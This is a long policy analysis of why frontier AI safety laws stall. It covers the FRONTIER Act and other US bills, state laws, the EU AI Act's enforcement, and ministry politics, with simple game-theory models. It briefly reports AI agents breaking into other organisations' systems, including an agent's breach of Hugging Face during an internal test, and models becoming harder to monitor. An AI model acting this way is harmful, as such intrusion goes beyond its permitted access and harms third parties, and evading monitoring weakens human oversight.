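A federal bill normally needs a committee's approval, a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. The November elections left Democrats with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They will still need four Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than Democrats have. President Trump's dislike of regulation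 is therefore probably the biggest obstacle, unless a bill also contains something he wants.

### The FRONTIER Act, April to December 2026

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began work on a safety-testing bill in April 2026, after Anthropic warned that its model Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public. During votes that day, she crossed the House floor to talk to Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, and the two quickly drafted the bill.

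Their first public text was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft of 4 June that also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the consumer group Public Citizen and the union federation AFL-CIO were among the critics of its restriction on states. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

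On 23 July three members of each party, including Trahan and Obernolte, introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The duties increase with a company's size (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Tier | Size, measured over 36 months | Duties added at this tier |
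|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly independent audit; register with the Department of Commerce |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Give a licensed outside verifier continuous access |

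The verifier would judge whether, with the company's precautions in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a material contribution to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. There is no agreed method for weighing the benefits against the risk, so the judgment would depend heavily on the verifiers and on whoever licenses them.

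If the danger were imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only with a new finding. The penalty for defying an order could reach $10 million per violation per day, ten times the maximum for breaking the other rules.

Published objections came mainly from supporters of regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, opposed the limits on state law and complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. According to the online analysis *Congress moves at tech pace*, however, any member of the public could report an incident in confidence under the bill. The sponsors had dropped the June draft's protection for employees, so a worker who reported an incident could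 lose their job. The nonprofit Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent.

As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no action on the bill since its referral to committee in July. On 17 September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published a revised outline. It would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Officials could also order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards, which is roughly what Fathom had asked for. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him. On 4 December lawmakers still did not agree on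 the core ideas of a law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Trahan will have to introduce hers again in January.

The July bill traded federal duties for limits on the states. If the duties are worth 3 to Democrats and −1 to Republicans, and a ban on stricter state laws is worth −2 to Democrats and 2 to Republicans, the package is worth 1 to each party and both should accept it. But as states pass stronger laws, Democrats have more to lose from the ban. If the ban's value to them falls to −4, the package is worth −1 to them and they refuse it. Republicans still refuse the duties without the ban.

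Whether this counts as a coordination failure depends on those values. If both parties would gain from the July bill, they have failed to reach a result that each prefers. If not, Congress is deadlocked because its members want different things. The elections also gave Democrats a reason to hold out for better terms in January, though the same president will still have to sign the result.

### Which committee gets to lead

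The June draft covered subjects from school curricula to cybersecurity and would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into separate bills. The House Science Committee approved eleven of these in July, while the FRONTIER Act was referred first to Energy and Commerce and then also to Science.

Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It went to the Homeland Security Committee and would let the Department of Homeland Security, rather than Commerce, shut down a model. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. Details in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted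 Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) suggest that it might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

Committee chairs who all want a law can still prevent one. Two chairs may each prefer either committee's bill to no law, but like their own committee's bill best. Each then has reason to hold out for as long as they expect the other to give way. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report from late November that disputes of this kind were slowing AI legislation. Faisal concludes that turf fights, not policy, are blocking a law.

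Members of Congress disagree about whether to create a new committee for AI. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to bring the Senate's AI work together, and Senator Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers. Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the specifics first. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. In the House, some incoming chairs lobbied against a select panel because they wanted to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

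But Faisal's conclusion goes too far. The eleven bills that the Science Committee approved were no longer held up by disputes over jurisdiction, yet none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The majority's leaders have the most control over which bills do. Speaker Mike Johnson said that month that developers "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

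The Senate's earlier attempt also suggests that central control may not be enough. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, ran the process through nine closed "AI Insight Forums". Bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) partly blame the secrecy, which they had objected to at the time. Their explanation looks weaker after months of hearings in 2026 also produced no law.

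### Attempts to stop the states

The many vetoes that keep Congress from imposing duties on developers also keep it from abolishing state duties. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A small, well-funded group of companies had a lot to gain from the moratorium and still lost, so Olson's logic does not explain every outcome. The vote is weak evidence of how many of the 99 senators would support federal duties.

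The White House then tried to override state laws without a statute. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission decided, by two votes to none, to ask for the public's views on a draft policy that would treat existing federal rules as overriding parts of state laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

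A state may back down before any court rules. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notices while facing suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Utah's frontier AI bill, HB 286, would have required safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers. It passed a House committee without dissent, but on 12 February the White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

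### How three states passed their laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share the same two thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue, and impose similar duties on safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law also protects whistleblowers, while New York's creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits. Of the three, only California's law was in force by December 2026.

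Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states, so the other party could not block the bills. The bills were also fairly mild. California's governor had vetoed a stricter one in 2024, and SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they do.

Anthropic and OpenAI also helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, according to Rebecca Kern in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). A company that expects some regulation anyway has good reason to help write the first version. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has called the approach "reverse federalism", in which matching laws in enough states amount to a national standard before Congress acts.

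Company support is not always necessary. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it. Control by one party is not always sufficient either. Utah's bill failed under a Republican state government because the president could, in effect, veto it. He had no such power over Democrats in California or New York.

Fifty state legislatures also have many more chances to pass a law than one Congress does. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills of all kinds in 2025, of which 131, or about 12 percent, became law. Most state bills fail too, and a few successes among fifty states don't prove that state politics is much more favourable to regulation.

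### Why opinion has not moved votes

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In an Annenberg survey from early 2026, which Hendrix cites, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 77 percent among Democrats and 53 percent among Republicans. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast.

Such answers put little pressure on individual members of Congress. Someone who says the government has done "too little" hasn't said whether they prefer Trahan's bill or Lieu's, or whether states should be free to go further. Because the bills stopped in committee or waited for a floor vote, most members never had to cast a vote on frontier AI that an opponent could use against them.

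It is also unclear how much of the concern is about catastrophic risk. More than half of voters said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, but the question combined the two. In a New York Times poll, 61 percent of likely voters opposed building data centres for AI. Many people dislike data centres for reasons such as electricity bills, and a politician can respond to that concern with a law on power prices, without regulating frontier models.

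An election in Utah suggests that supporting such rules need not end a Republican's career. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill that the White House opposed, beat a sitting senator in the June primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. But many issues affect a primary, and the real test of public opinion will come only when the members elected in November take their seats.

### The case for holding back

Many opponents think Congress is right to wait. Speaker Johnson argues that AI companies can slow down on their own if they think it necessary, and that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China. This is a serious argument against halting development, but a much weaker one against the FRONTIER Act, which would let development continue unless officials found an imminent catastrophic risk. Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor of the act, worries instead that fifty different state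 laws would hold American companies back in competing with China. That is a reason to pass a federal law, provided it replaces the state ones.

Leicht, who takes the risks seriously, makes a more careful case against early rules. To win support for restrictions on future systems, advocates have to describe dangers that haven't appeared yet. If the dangers are slow to arrive, officials stop believing the warnings, as he thinks happened to some extent with AI-assisted biological weapons. Early bills also unite opponents, and California's failed bill of 2024 left behind an organised opposition. He would have spent the first years building expert public bodies, which attract less resistance, and postponed the fight over binding rules until the risks were easier to see.

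Leicht wrote in December 2024. By the autumn of 2026 AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so his reasons for delay now support acting, at least on cyberattacks and loss of control. His warning about setting detailed rules too early still applies. Colorado rewrote its law before any court had tested it, and the FRONTIER Act would give a new office in the Commerce Department 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

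Others fear that regulation will entrench the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors that a newcomer can't. The FRONTIER Act's tiers partly meet this objection, since a small developer would mainly have to publish reports on its models and disclose serious incidents. Companies' influence over the content of the rules is harder to guard against. The June draft's frontier provisions appear to draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and Anthropic and OpenAI had helped to shape two of those laws. Kern therefore expects less industry resistance to a federal law on that model, but critics of regulatory capture could cite the same involvement as evidence that the companies got the rules they wanted.

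## How the foreign and domestic obstacles reinforce each other: the European Union

American opponents of AI regulation often cite what China might do, so a foreign government's choices affect which laws can pass in Congress. In turn, when one country's legislature blocks strict rules, legislators elsewhere have a reason to hold back. The European Union is a good place to look for this loop because it competes with the United States and China, its laws need the support of national governments and a parliament, and it already imposes safety duties on frontier developers that US federal law does not.

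### Negotiating at two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international talks as a two-level game, in which a leader must satisfy both other governments and the parties, ministries and interest groups whose support the leader needs at home. Putnam uses "ratification" for any process by which these domestic groups accept or reject a deal, from a vote in the US Senate to trade unions deciding whether to tolerate the spending cuts in a loan agreement. They can't amend the deal without reopening the international talks, so they have to choose between that deal and none.

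A government's win-set is the range of international agreements it could get accepted at home. Suppose governments A and B are negotiating a common level of strictness for AI rules, from 0 to 10. A's parliament would accept any level from 3 upwards and B's any level up to 5, so they can agree on anything from 3 to 5. If A's parliament raises its minimum to 4, the range shrinks in A's favour, because A's negotiator can truthfully say that nothing weaker would pass at home. But if the minimum rises to 6, the win-sets no longer overlap and the talks fail.

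The size of a win-set depends partly on what people lose if there is no deal. Those who would lose little are hard to please, so Putnam expected self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements than small, dependent ones. It also depends on ratification rules. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 senators can block it. Publicity can shrink a win-set by drawing in groups that don't much mind if the talks collapse. Adding a second subject to the talks can widen it, because a group that loses on one subject may gain on the other.

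A government may break a signed agreement because it gains by cheating, as in the prisoner's dilemma (voluntary defection), or because it wants to comply but can't get the deal accepted at home (involuntary defection). During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a way of valuing imports known as the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to approve the change. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which kind of defection it is, since a government that wants to cheat can blame its parliament. Negotiators who expect a rejection at home may also drop a deal before anyone votes on it.

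Disagreement within governments can also help countries reach an agreement. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, the United States promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices, and Japan promised to aim for faster growth. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus, but he would have found it difficult and perhaps impossible to enact alone, so he let other countries appear to push him into it. Putnam concedes that it is hard to establish what would have happened without the summit. But if he is right, an agreement on frontier AI needs politicians in each country who already want rules and lack only the votes that a foreign promise could win them.

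### How two cautious governments hold each other back

Foreign decisions can change what passes at home even when nobody is negotiating. Suppose two countries each have a parliament of 100 members considering an AI law with a strictness of 6. In each parliament, 40 members would vote for the law and 35 against it whatever the other country did. The remaining 25 would support it only if they expected the other country's rules to have a strictness of at least 5. If they expect less, the law gets 40 votes and fails, and the government can pass nothing stricter than a mild law with a strictness of 2. If they expect 5 or more, the law passes with 65 votes.

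If each government expects the other to stop at 2, both pass laws at 2, and if each expects 6, both can pass laws at 6. The expectations come true in both cases, so (2, 2) and (6, 6) are both stable. At (2, 2), the conditional members in each parliament can point to the other country's mild law as proof that they were right to be careful. A split between 6 and 2 is unstable because either the country at 2 moves up to 6, or the country at 6 loses the support of its conditional members and returns to 2.

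This is a stag hunt, like the one between whole countries, except that only a quarter of each parliament has to base its vote on what other countries do. The other 75 members vote the same way regardless, but the law still fails because other countries are not regulating too.

A government that could pass a law at 6 whatever happened abroad would break the deadlock, because the other would then follow. A 4 would not be enough, because the other country's conditional members want to see at least a 5. If 55 members of a parliament opposed the strict law regardless, foreign rules would make no difference. That parliament would prefer light regulation, but from outside its law would look the same as that of a country in deadlock.

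### The fight over foundation models in 2023

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act mainly regulated how people use AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament backed duties for developers of foundation models. That November, Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that the Union's three largest countries wanted codes of conduct instead. They set out their position in a "non-paper", an informal document governments use to test an idea.

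France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Companies could choose whether to sign a code, which would bind them once they had signed, and there would be no penalties at first, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Developers would publish technical data sheets with a model's intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe, and a European body would draw up guidelines.

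In Germany the economy and digital ministries, which shared responsibility for the Act, supported regulating uses of AI and not the models themselves. The economy ministers of the three countries had met in Rome a few weeks earlier to discuss a common approach to AI. Two European start-ups building foundation models, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, had also pressed for lighter rules. The Parliament's negotiators, who wanted duties in the law itself, were on the other side, as was a group of AI experts who sent the German government a letter of concern on 28 November.

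Some of the paper's arguments had nothing to do with foreign competitors. TechInformed quotes its claim that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such" and its objection to "un-tested norms". A government that believed these arguments would have opposed the duties even if the United States had already adopted them. However, Chatham House, a London research institute, attributes the French and German lobbying to concerns about competitiveness. A government with those concerns might have accepted the duties if American developers had faced them too, so the episode is consistent with both a preference for lighter rules and a fear of regulating first.

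The three governments were in a strong bargaining position because of how the EU votes. A law of this kind normally needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the Union's population. Blocking one takes at least four countries with more than 35 percent of the population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47 percent between them, so they needed only one more country to block the Act. But a breakdown in December could have delayed the whole Act, including the parts they supported, because European elections were due in June 2024.

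The compromise of December 2023 kept duties in the law and divided them into two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties such as documentation. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, attack their own models to find weaknesses, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. These additional duties apply even if a model is released openly. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws, so it also covers models trained with less computation.

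The Act kept codes of practice, but in a smaller role. A company can follow a code to show that it complies, but a company that refuses to sign must still obey the law. Chatham House says that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the requirements for foundation models. They won a place for codes and lighter duties for the lower tier of models, but not their main demand, which was to keep duties on foundation models out of the law. All 27 governments endorsed the text in February 2024.

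### From a law on paper to enforcement

The EU published the code of practice on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties on models took effect. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed, and so has Mistral, which had sought lighter rules in 2023. Chatham House considers the code vulnerable to geopolitical pressure because it isn't binding. The US government might get the code weakened, but the duties on models would stay in force until EU legislators changed them.

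They did change other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, after lobbying by American and European technology companies and complaints from Washington. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, denied that the Commission was "backing down", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. She said companies needed standards and guidelines before the rules on high-risk uses could apply.

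The amended Act postpones those rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and sets a date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys. The Legal 500 notes that the Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, cite the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* reports that the lawyer Joerg Heidrich thought the original deadline practically impossible to meet. But the package's stated aims included making Europe more competitive, so the late standards and authorities were not the only reason for the delay.

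The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on frontier models. It also gave the Commission's AI Office more enforcement power, including over certain systems built on general-purpose models, according to Mediafax's *UE simplifică normele privind IA de stimulare a inovării*. The delay mainly relieved businesses that sell or use AI for sensitive purposes, many of them European, whereas the frontier duties fall mostly on American and Chinese developers. The delay is therefore poor evidence that the EU has retreated from regulating frontier AI.

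Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, appoint outside experts to evaluate a model and order a company to fix it. It started in late August by sending questions about safety to about ten developers of the most advanced models and questions about copyright and training data to about twenty companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

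*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on their recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. These requests are not findings that a company has broken the law, and they do not indicate what the Commission will do if an answer is unsatisfactory.

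The EU has few people to judge the answers. Its AI safety unit has about 40 staff, according to the Indian Express, and it appointed the 60 outside experts on the Act's scientific panel only in June 2026. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the Act who left the Commission in 2024, said those responsible had wanted to pass the law first and think about implementation later. According to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), even access to that model took the EU three months longer.

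In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other campaign groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to check those declarations, for instance on computing power and test results. That would require staff and equipment, but not a new law.

The Act itself has a gap that is harder to close. It generally exempts research and testing before a model's release in Europe, so the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test, fell into a grey area. Since such accidents can happen before release, a government that took them seriously would have reason to extend the law. In the autumn of 2026, EU leaders faced the question of whether to do so while other countries held back.

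### Waiting for others, or content with the rules it has?

Von der Leyen's meeting on 4 September produced no decision on whether to tighten the rules. Jim Hagemann Snabe, her envoy for industrial AI, explained how Europe could profit from the technology, while others raised its dangers. According to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026), she used her State of the Union speech twelve days later to call for pacing the development of frontier models and to promise closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries. The list of initiatives in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) includes bringing the main developers together to discuss how Europe can support their own efforts to slow down, but it contains no new duties for them.

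Several motives could produce this caution, and they lead to different expectations about what the EU will do when other countries change their rules.

| What holds the EU back | If its rivals tighten their rules | If its rivals relax their rules |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock: it fears being stricter than others | It tightens too | It relaxes too |
| Preference: it thinks its present rules are about right | No change | No change |
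| Catching up: it wants strong AI developers first | It stays lenient until it has them | It stays lenient until it has them |
| Lack of capacity: it can't yet enforce more | No change until staff and standards are ready | No change |

The Act itself is hard to reconcile with the deadlock account. The EU adopted binding duties on frontier models in 2024, when the United States had no comparable law. In the two-parliament example, a government that expects its rival to stay at 2 cannot do that. The account could still hold if legislators passed the Act expecting other countries to follow, perhaps through the Brussels effect. European leaders did hail the Act as a blueprint. On that reading, the expectation faded after Trump returned to office in January 2025.

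The revised account predicts that the EU would then relax its rules, and within a year the Commission had proposed the Omnibus. But lack of capacity explains much better why the EU chose to delay the rules for high-risk uses, since those were the rules that lacked standards and national authorities. If the EU had feared driving AI developers away, it would have started with the duties on frontier models, whose developers compete worldwide. Fear of American retaliation should also have led it to relax those duties, because most of the leading companies are American. Instead, the duties came into force on schedule, a little over six months after Trump took office, and the power to impose fines followed a year later.

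There is almost no evidence on the other half of the prediction, that the EU tightens its rules when its rivals do. California's law took effect in January 2026 and South Korea's three weeks later, and the EU still approved the Omnibus in June. This is weak evidence that the EU is indifferent to what others do, because California mainly requires disclosure, while the EU already required risk assessment and testing. California's law therefore gave Europeans no reason to feel they had fallen behind. In the example's terms, no rival has reached 5. The EU also took about three years to pass the AI Act, so even a government that wanted to respond would be unlikely to have finished by December.

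France is a more revealing case because its position has changed, while Washington's has not. In 2023 it wanted codes of conduct. In early 2025 President Emmanuel Macron warned that if the Americans and the Chinese had all the leading companies, Europe might have the world's best regulations and nothing to regulate. He was arguing that Europe should catch up, and stricter American rules would not have addressed that concern. On 1 December 2026 his digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said Europe must play an important role in creating a framework for AI safety. She rejected the idea that the subject was other regions' business, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*.

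No strict American law appeared in between, but AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and Anthropic had warned about Mythos. The most likely cause is therefore that the danger had come to look greater, which would be a change of preference. However, Le Hénanff was talking about an international framework, and a government may want one because it won't accept stricter duties on its own.

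The other calls for a global agreement are ambiguous in the same way. Brussels had renewed its push for one after the American elections, hoping that a weakened Trump would be easier to persuade, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Virkkunen has predicted that countries unwilling to regulate AI will soon come back to the idea, because without guardrails there could be very serious incidents. A government caught in a deadlock would talk this way, but so would one that is happy with its own rules and wants protection from foreign models. A government trying to catch up would also gain if the leaders had to slow down. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said at the same ministers' meeting that Europe needs to catch up in advanced models, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

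Besides calling for a pact, Hungary proposed an EU team of experts that could slow or stop risky models, in a discussion paper of October 2026, according to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*. At least one member government is therefore ready to consider stronger European powers before the United States or China has agreed to anything, although its technology minister also wants an international agreement. Virkkunen, by contrast, said that autumn that the EU already had enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. If she meant it, the Commission's reluctance to propose more reflects its own preference and has little to do with what rivals might do.

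The record fits best with a Union that can pass a moderate law whatever others do but hesitates to go further alone. In the example, such a government has a limit of 4 when it expects to act alone and 6 when it expects others to join it. Deadlock would then explain why Europe stops at 4 rather than 6, including its reluctance to cover testing before release, but not whether it has a law at all. It would also explain why the Act hasn't brought others along, if their swing voters want to see more than a 4 before they act. But the evidence that Europe's limit depends on others is mainly one unnamed person's account of what officials were asking themselves after the September meeting, and officials can raise a worry without acting on it.

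Putnam's work suggests how the EU might overcome its hesitation without waiting for anyone else. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November, covering both investment and safety. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, spoke to them about competitiveness, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, joined the discussion of AI's effects on society. Von der Leyen said "tech sovereignty" would take at least €500 billion of investment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

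Governments that mainly want European models could accept stricter safety duties in return for that money, and governments that mainly want safety could accept the spending. The leaders did not make this bargain in Dublin. On safety, European Council president António Costa named the G7, the G20 and the United Nations as places to promote international standards, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026).

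The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027. If they agree to cover testing before release while Congress is still arguing, deadlock was never the main obstacle. If they refuse, but change their minds soon after the US passes a strict law, deadlock probably was the main obstacle. If they keep refusing even after such a law passes, that would suggest they are content with the present rules or are protecting developers like Mistral. An exemption for smaller European companies would point to protection.

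## How ministries weaken or block a common policy

Germany's opposition in 2023 to legal duties on foundation models came from its economy and digital ministries. If its interior or justice ministry had been in charge of the AI Act, Germany might have taken a different position in Brussels. In countries where the cabinet writes most laws, ministries usually settle their disagreements before parliament sees a bill, so they can weaken or drop a proposal without anyone voting on it.

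### Why ministries want different things

The political scientist Graham Allison, who studied the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, argued that a government's decision is often one that nobody in it would have chosen. Officials in different posts each control part of the problem, and the policy results from their bargaining. Allison called this bureaucratic politics. The officials may all be acting in good faith. One who has spent ten years attracting foreign investment, for example, may see a strict AI law more as a threat to investment than as a protection.

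A ministry's mandate determines what the public will blame its minister for. A finance minister answers for slow growth and an interior minister for a terrorist attack, so the finance minister may think a bill reckless while the interior minister thinks it overdue. Ministries also defend their share of the budget. The US Air Force protested against President Kennedy's first defence budget because its share of the total fell, even though its funding rose by about 4 percent. A ministry may likewise oppose a sensible AI regulator that it would not control.

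Most economic ministries have client industries, the businesses they fund, license or speak for. An industry ministry regularly hears from AI developers and companies that want to use their products, but rarely from people whom an AI-assisted attack might hurt in five years. Expertise can also tilt policy towards industry. The ministry that pays for AI research tends to employ the officials who understand the technology, so other ministries depend on its view of which rules are workable.

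From these incentives one would expect roughly the following positions.

| Ministry | What it answers for | What it tends to want from AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Growth, tax revenue, public spending | Fast adoption and few new bodies to pay for |
| Trade | Exports and access to foreign markets | Rules that match other countries' and don't provoke retaliation |
| Industry | Investment and domestic companies | Light duties, subsidies and time to adapt |
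| Digital | Computing, data and often AI research | The lead on AI, with support for domestic developers |
| Interior | Crime, terrorism, borders | Strict limits on misuse, but freedom for the police to use AI |
| Defence | Military strength | Early access to the best models and an exemption for the armed forces |
| Justice | Courts, rights, liability | Clear responsibility for harm and consistency with existing law |
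| Foreign affairs | Alliances and treaties | International agreements, and a position at home that makes them credible |

Most of these ministries favour some rules and oppose others. Interior and defence ministries, for example, may want strict duties on developers but none on the police or the army. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

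Critics of Allison point out that a president or prime minister appoints the ministers and can overrule them. A leader who lets a dispute between ministries drag on may not care much about the law. This objection is fair, and it implies that if a leader has taken charge of AI policy and the rules are still weak, disputes between ministries are probably not the main reason.

### How a bill clears the cabinet

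A bill in a cabinet government typically goes through five stages, and it can fail at any of them.

1. The prime minister or cabinet gives the subject to a lead ministry, which drafts the policy and answers for it. If two ministries both claim AI, drafting may not start until one gives way. A reorganisation can also remove the lead ministry, as when Britain abolished its technology ministry.
2. A unit in the lead ministry writes a first draft. Its own minister can drop the idea before other ministries hear of it.
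3. Other ministries read the draft for effects on their own work. The finance ministry looks at the cost, and the justice ministry at the fit with existing law. Any of them can object, or take months to reply.
4. Officials try to settle the objections. They pass the rest up to senior officials and then to ministers, who may trade the bill for something else.
5. The cabinet approves the bill and the government finds time for it in parliament. If there is no time, the bill waits, and an election may finish it off.

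In the standard procedure for coordinating policy, one unit drafts a proposal and the others check it (Radtke, Hustedt and Klinnert, 2016, *Inter-Ministerial Working Groups as a Panacea for Coordination Problems?*). Renate Mayntz and Fritz Scharpf, who studied the German federal ministries in the 1970s, called this negative coordination. Each ministry checks the proposal only for harm to its own remit, so the parts that no ministry objects to survive, and no ministry has to check whether the result still solves the problem.

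Scharpf and Mohr (1994), in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*, write that the German cabinet was generally unwilling to act while ministries still disagreed. A ministry could therefore usually block a bill by continuing to object, even if it couldn't win the argument in cabinet, so drafters designed their proposals to avoid objections.

Scharpf and Mohr also calculate how quickly agreement becomes less likely as more ministries are involved. If policy options are scattered at random and the ministries' preferences are unrelated, an option that one ministry likes has a 1/2 chance of suiting a second ministry and a 1/4 chance of suiting both a second and a third. With *n* ministries, the chance that it suits all of them is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or 1/16 for five and 1/128 for eight. Real drafters don't choose options at random, so these figures are a guide to how many ideas they must rule out,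 not to how many bills fail.

The procedure ensures that no new policy makes any ministry worse off. But Scharpf and Mohr note that when outside events make the existing rules worse, any ministry that is still better off without an update can block it. For example, computer misuse laws that seemed adequate in 2022 may not be adequate once AI agents can break into other organisations' systems by themselves, yet a ministry whose client industries are doing well has no reason to revise them.

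Mayntz and Scharpf contrasted this with positive coordination, in which ministries write a proposal together from the start. The proposal can be bolder, but it takes more time to write. It also requires more trust, because an official who reveals what a ministry would accept weakens its bargaining position.

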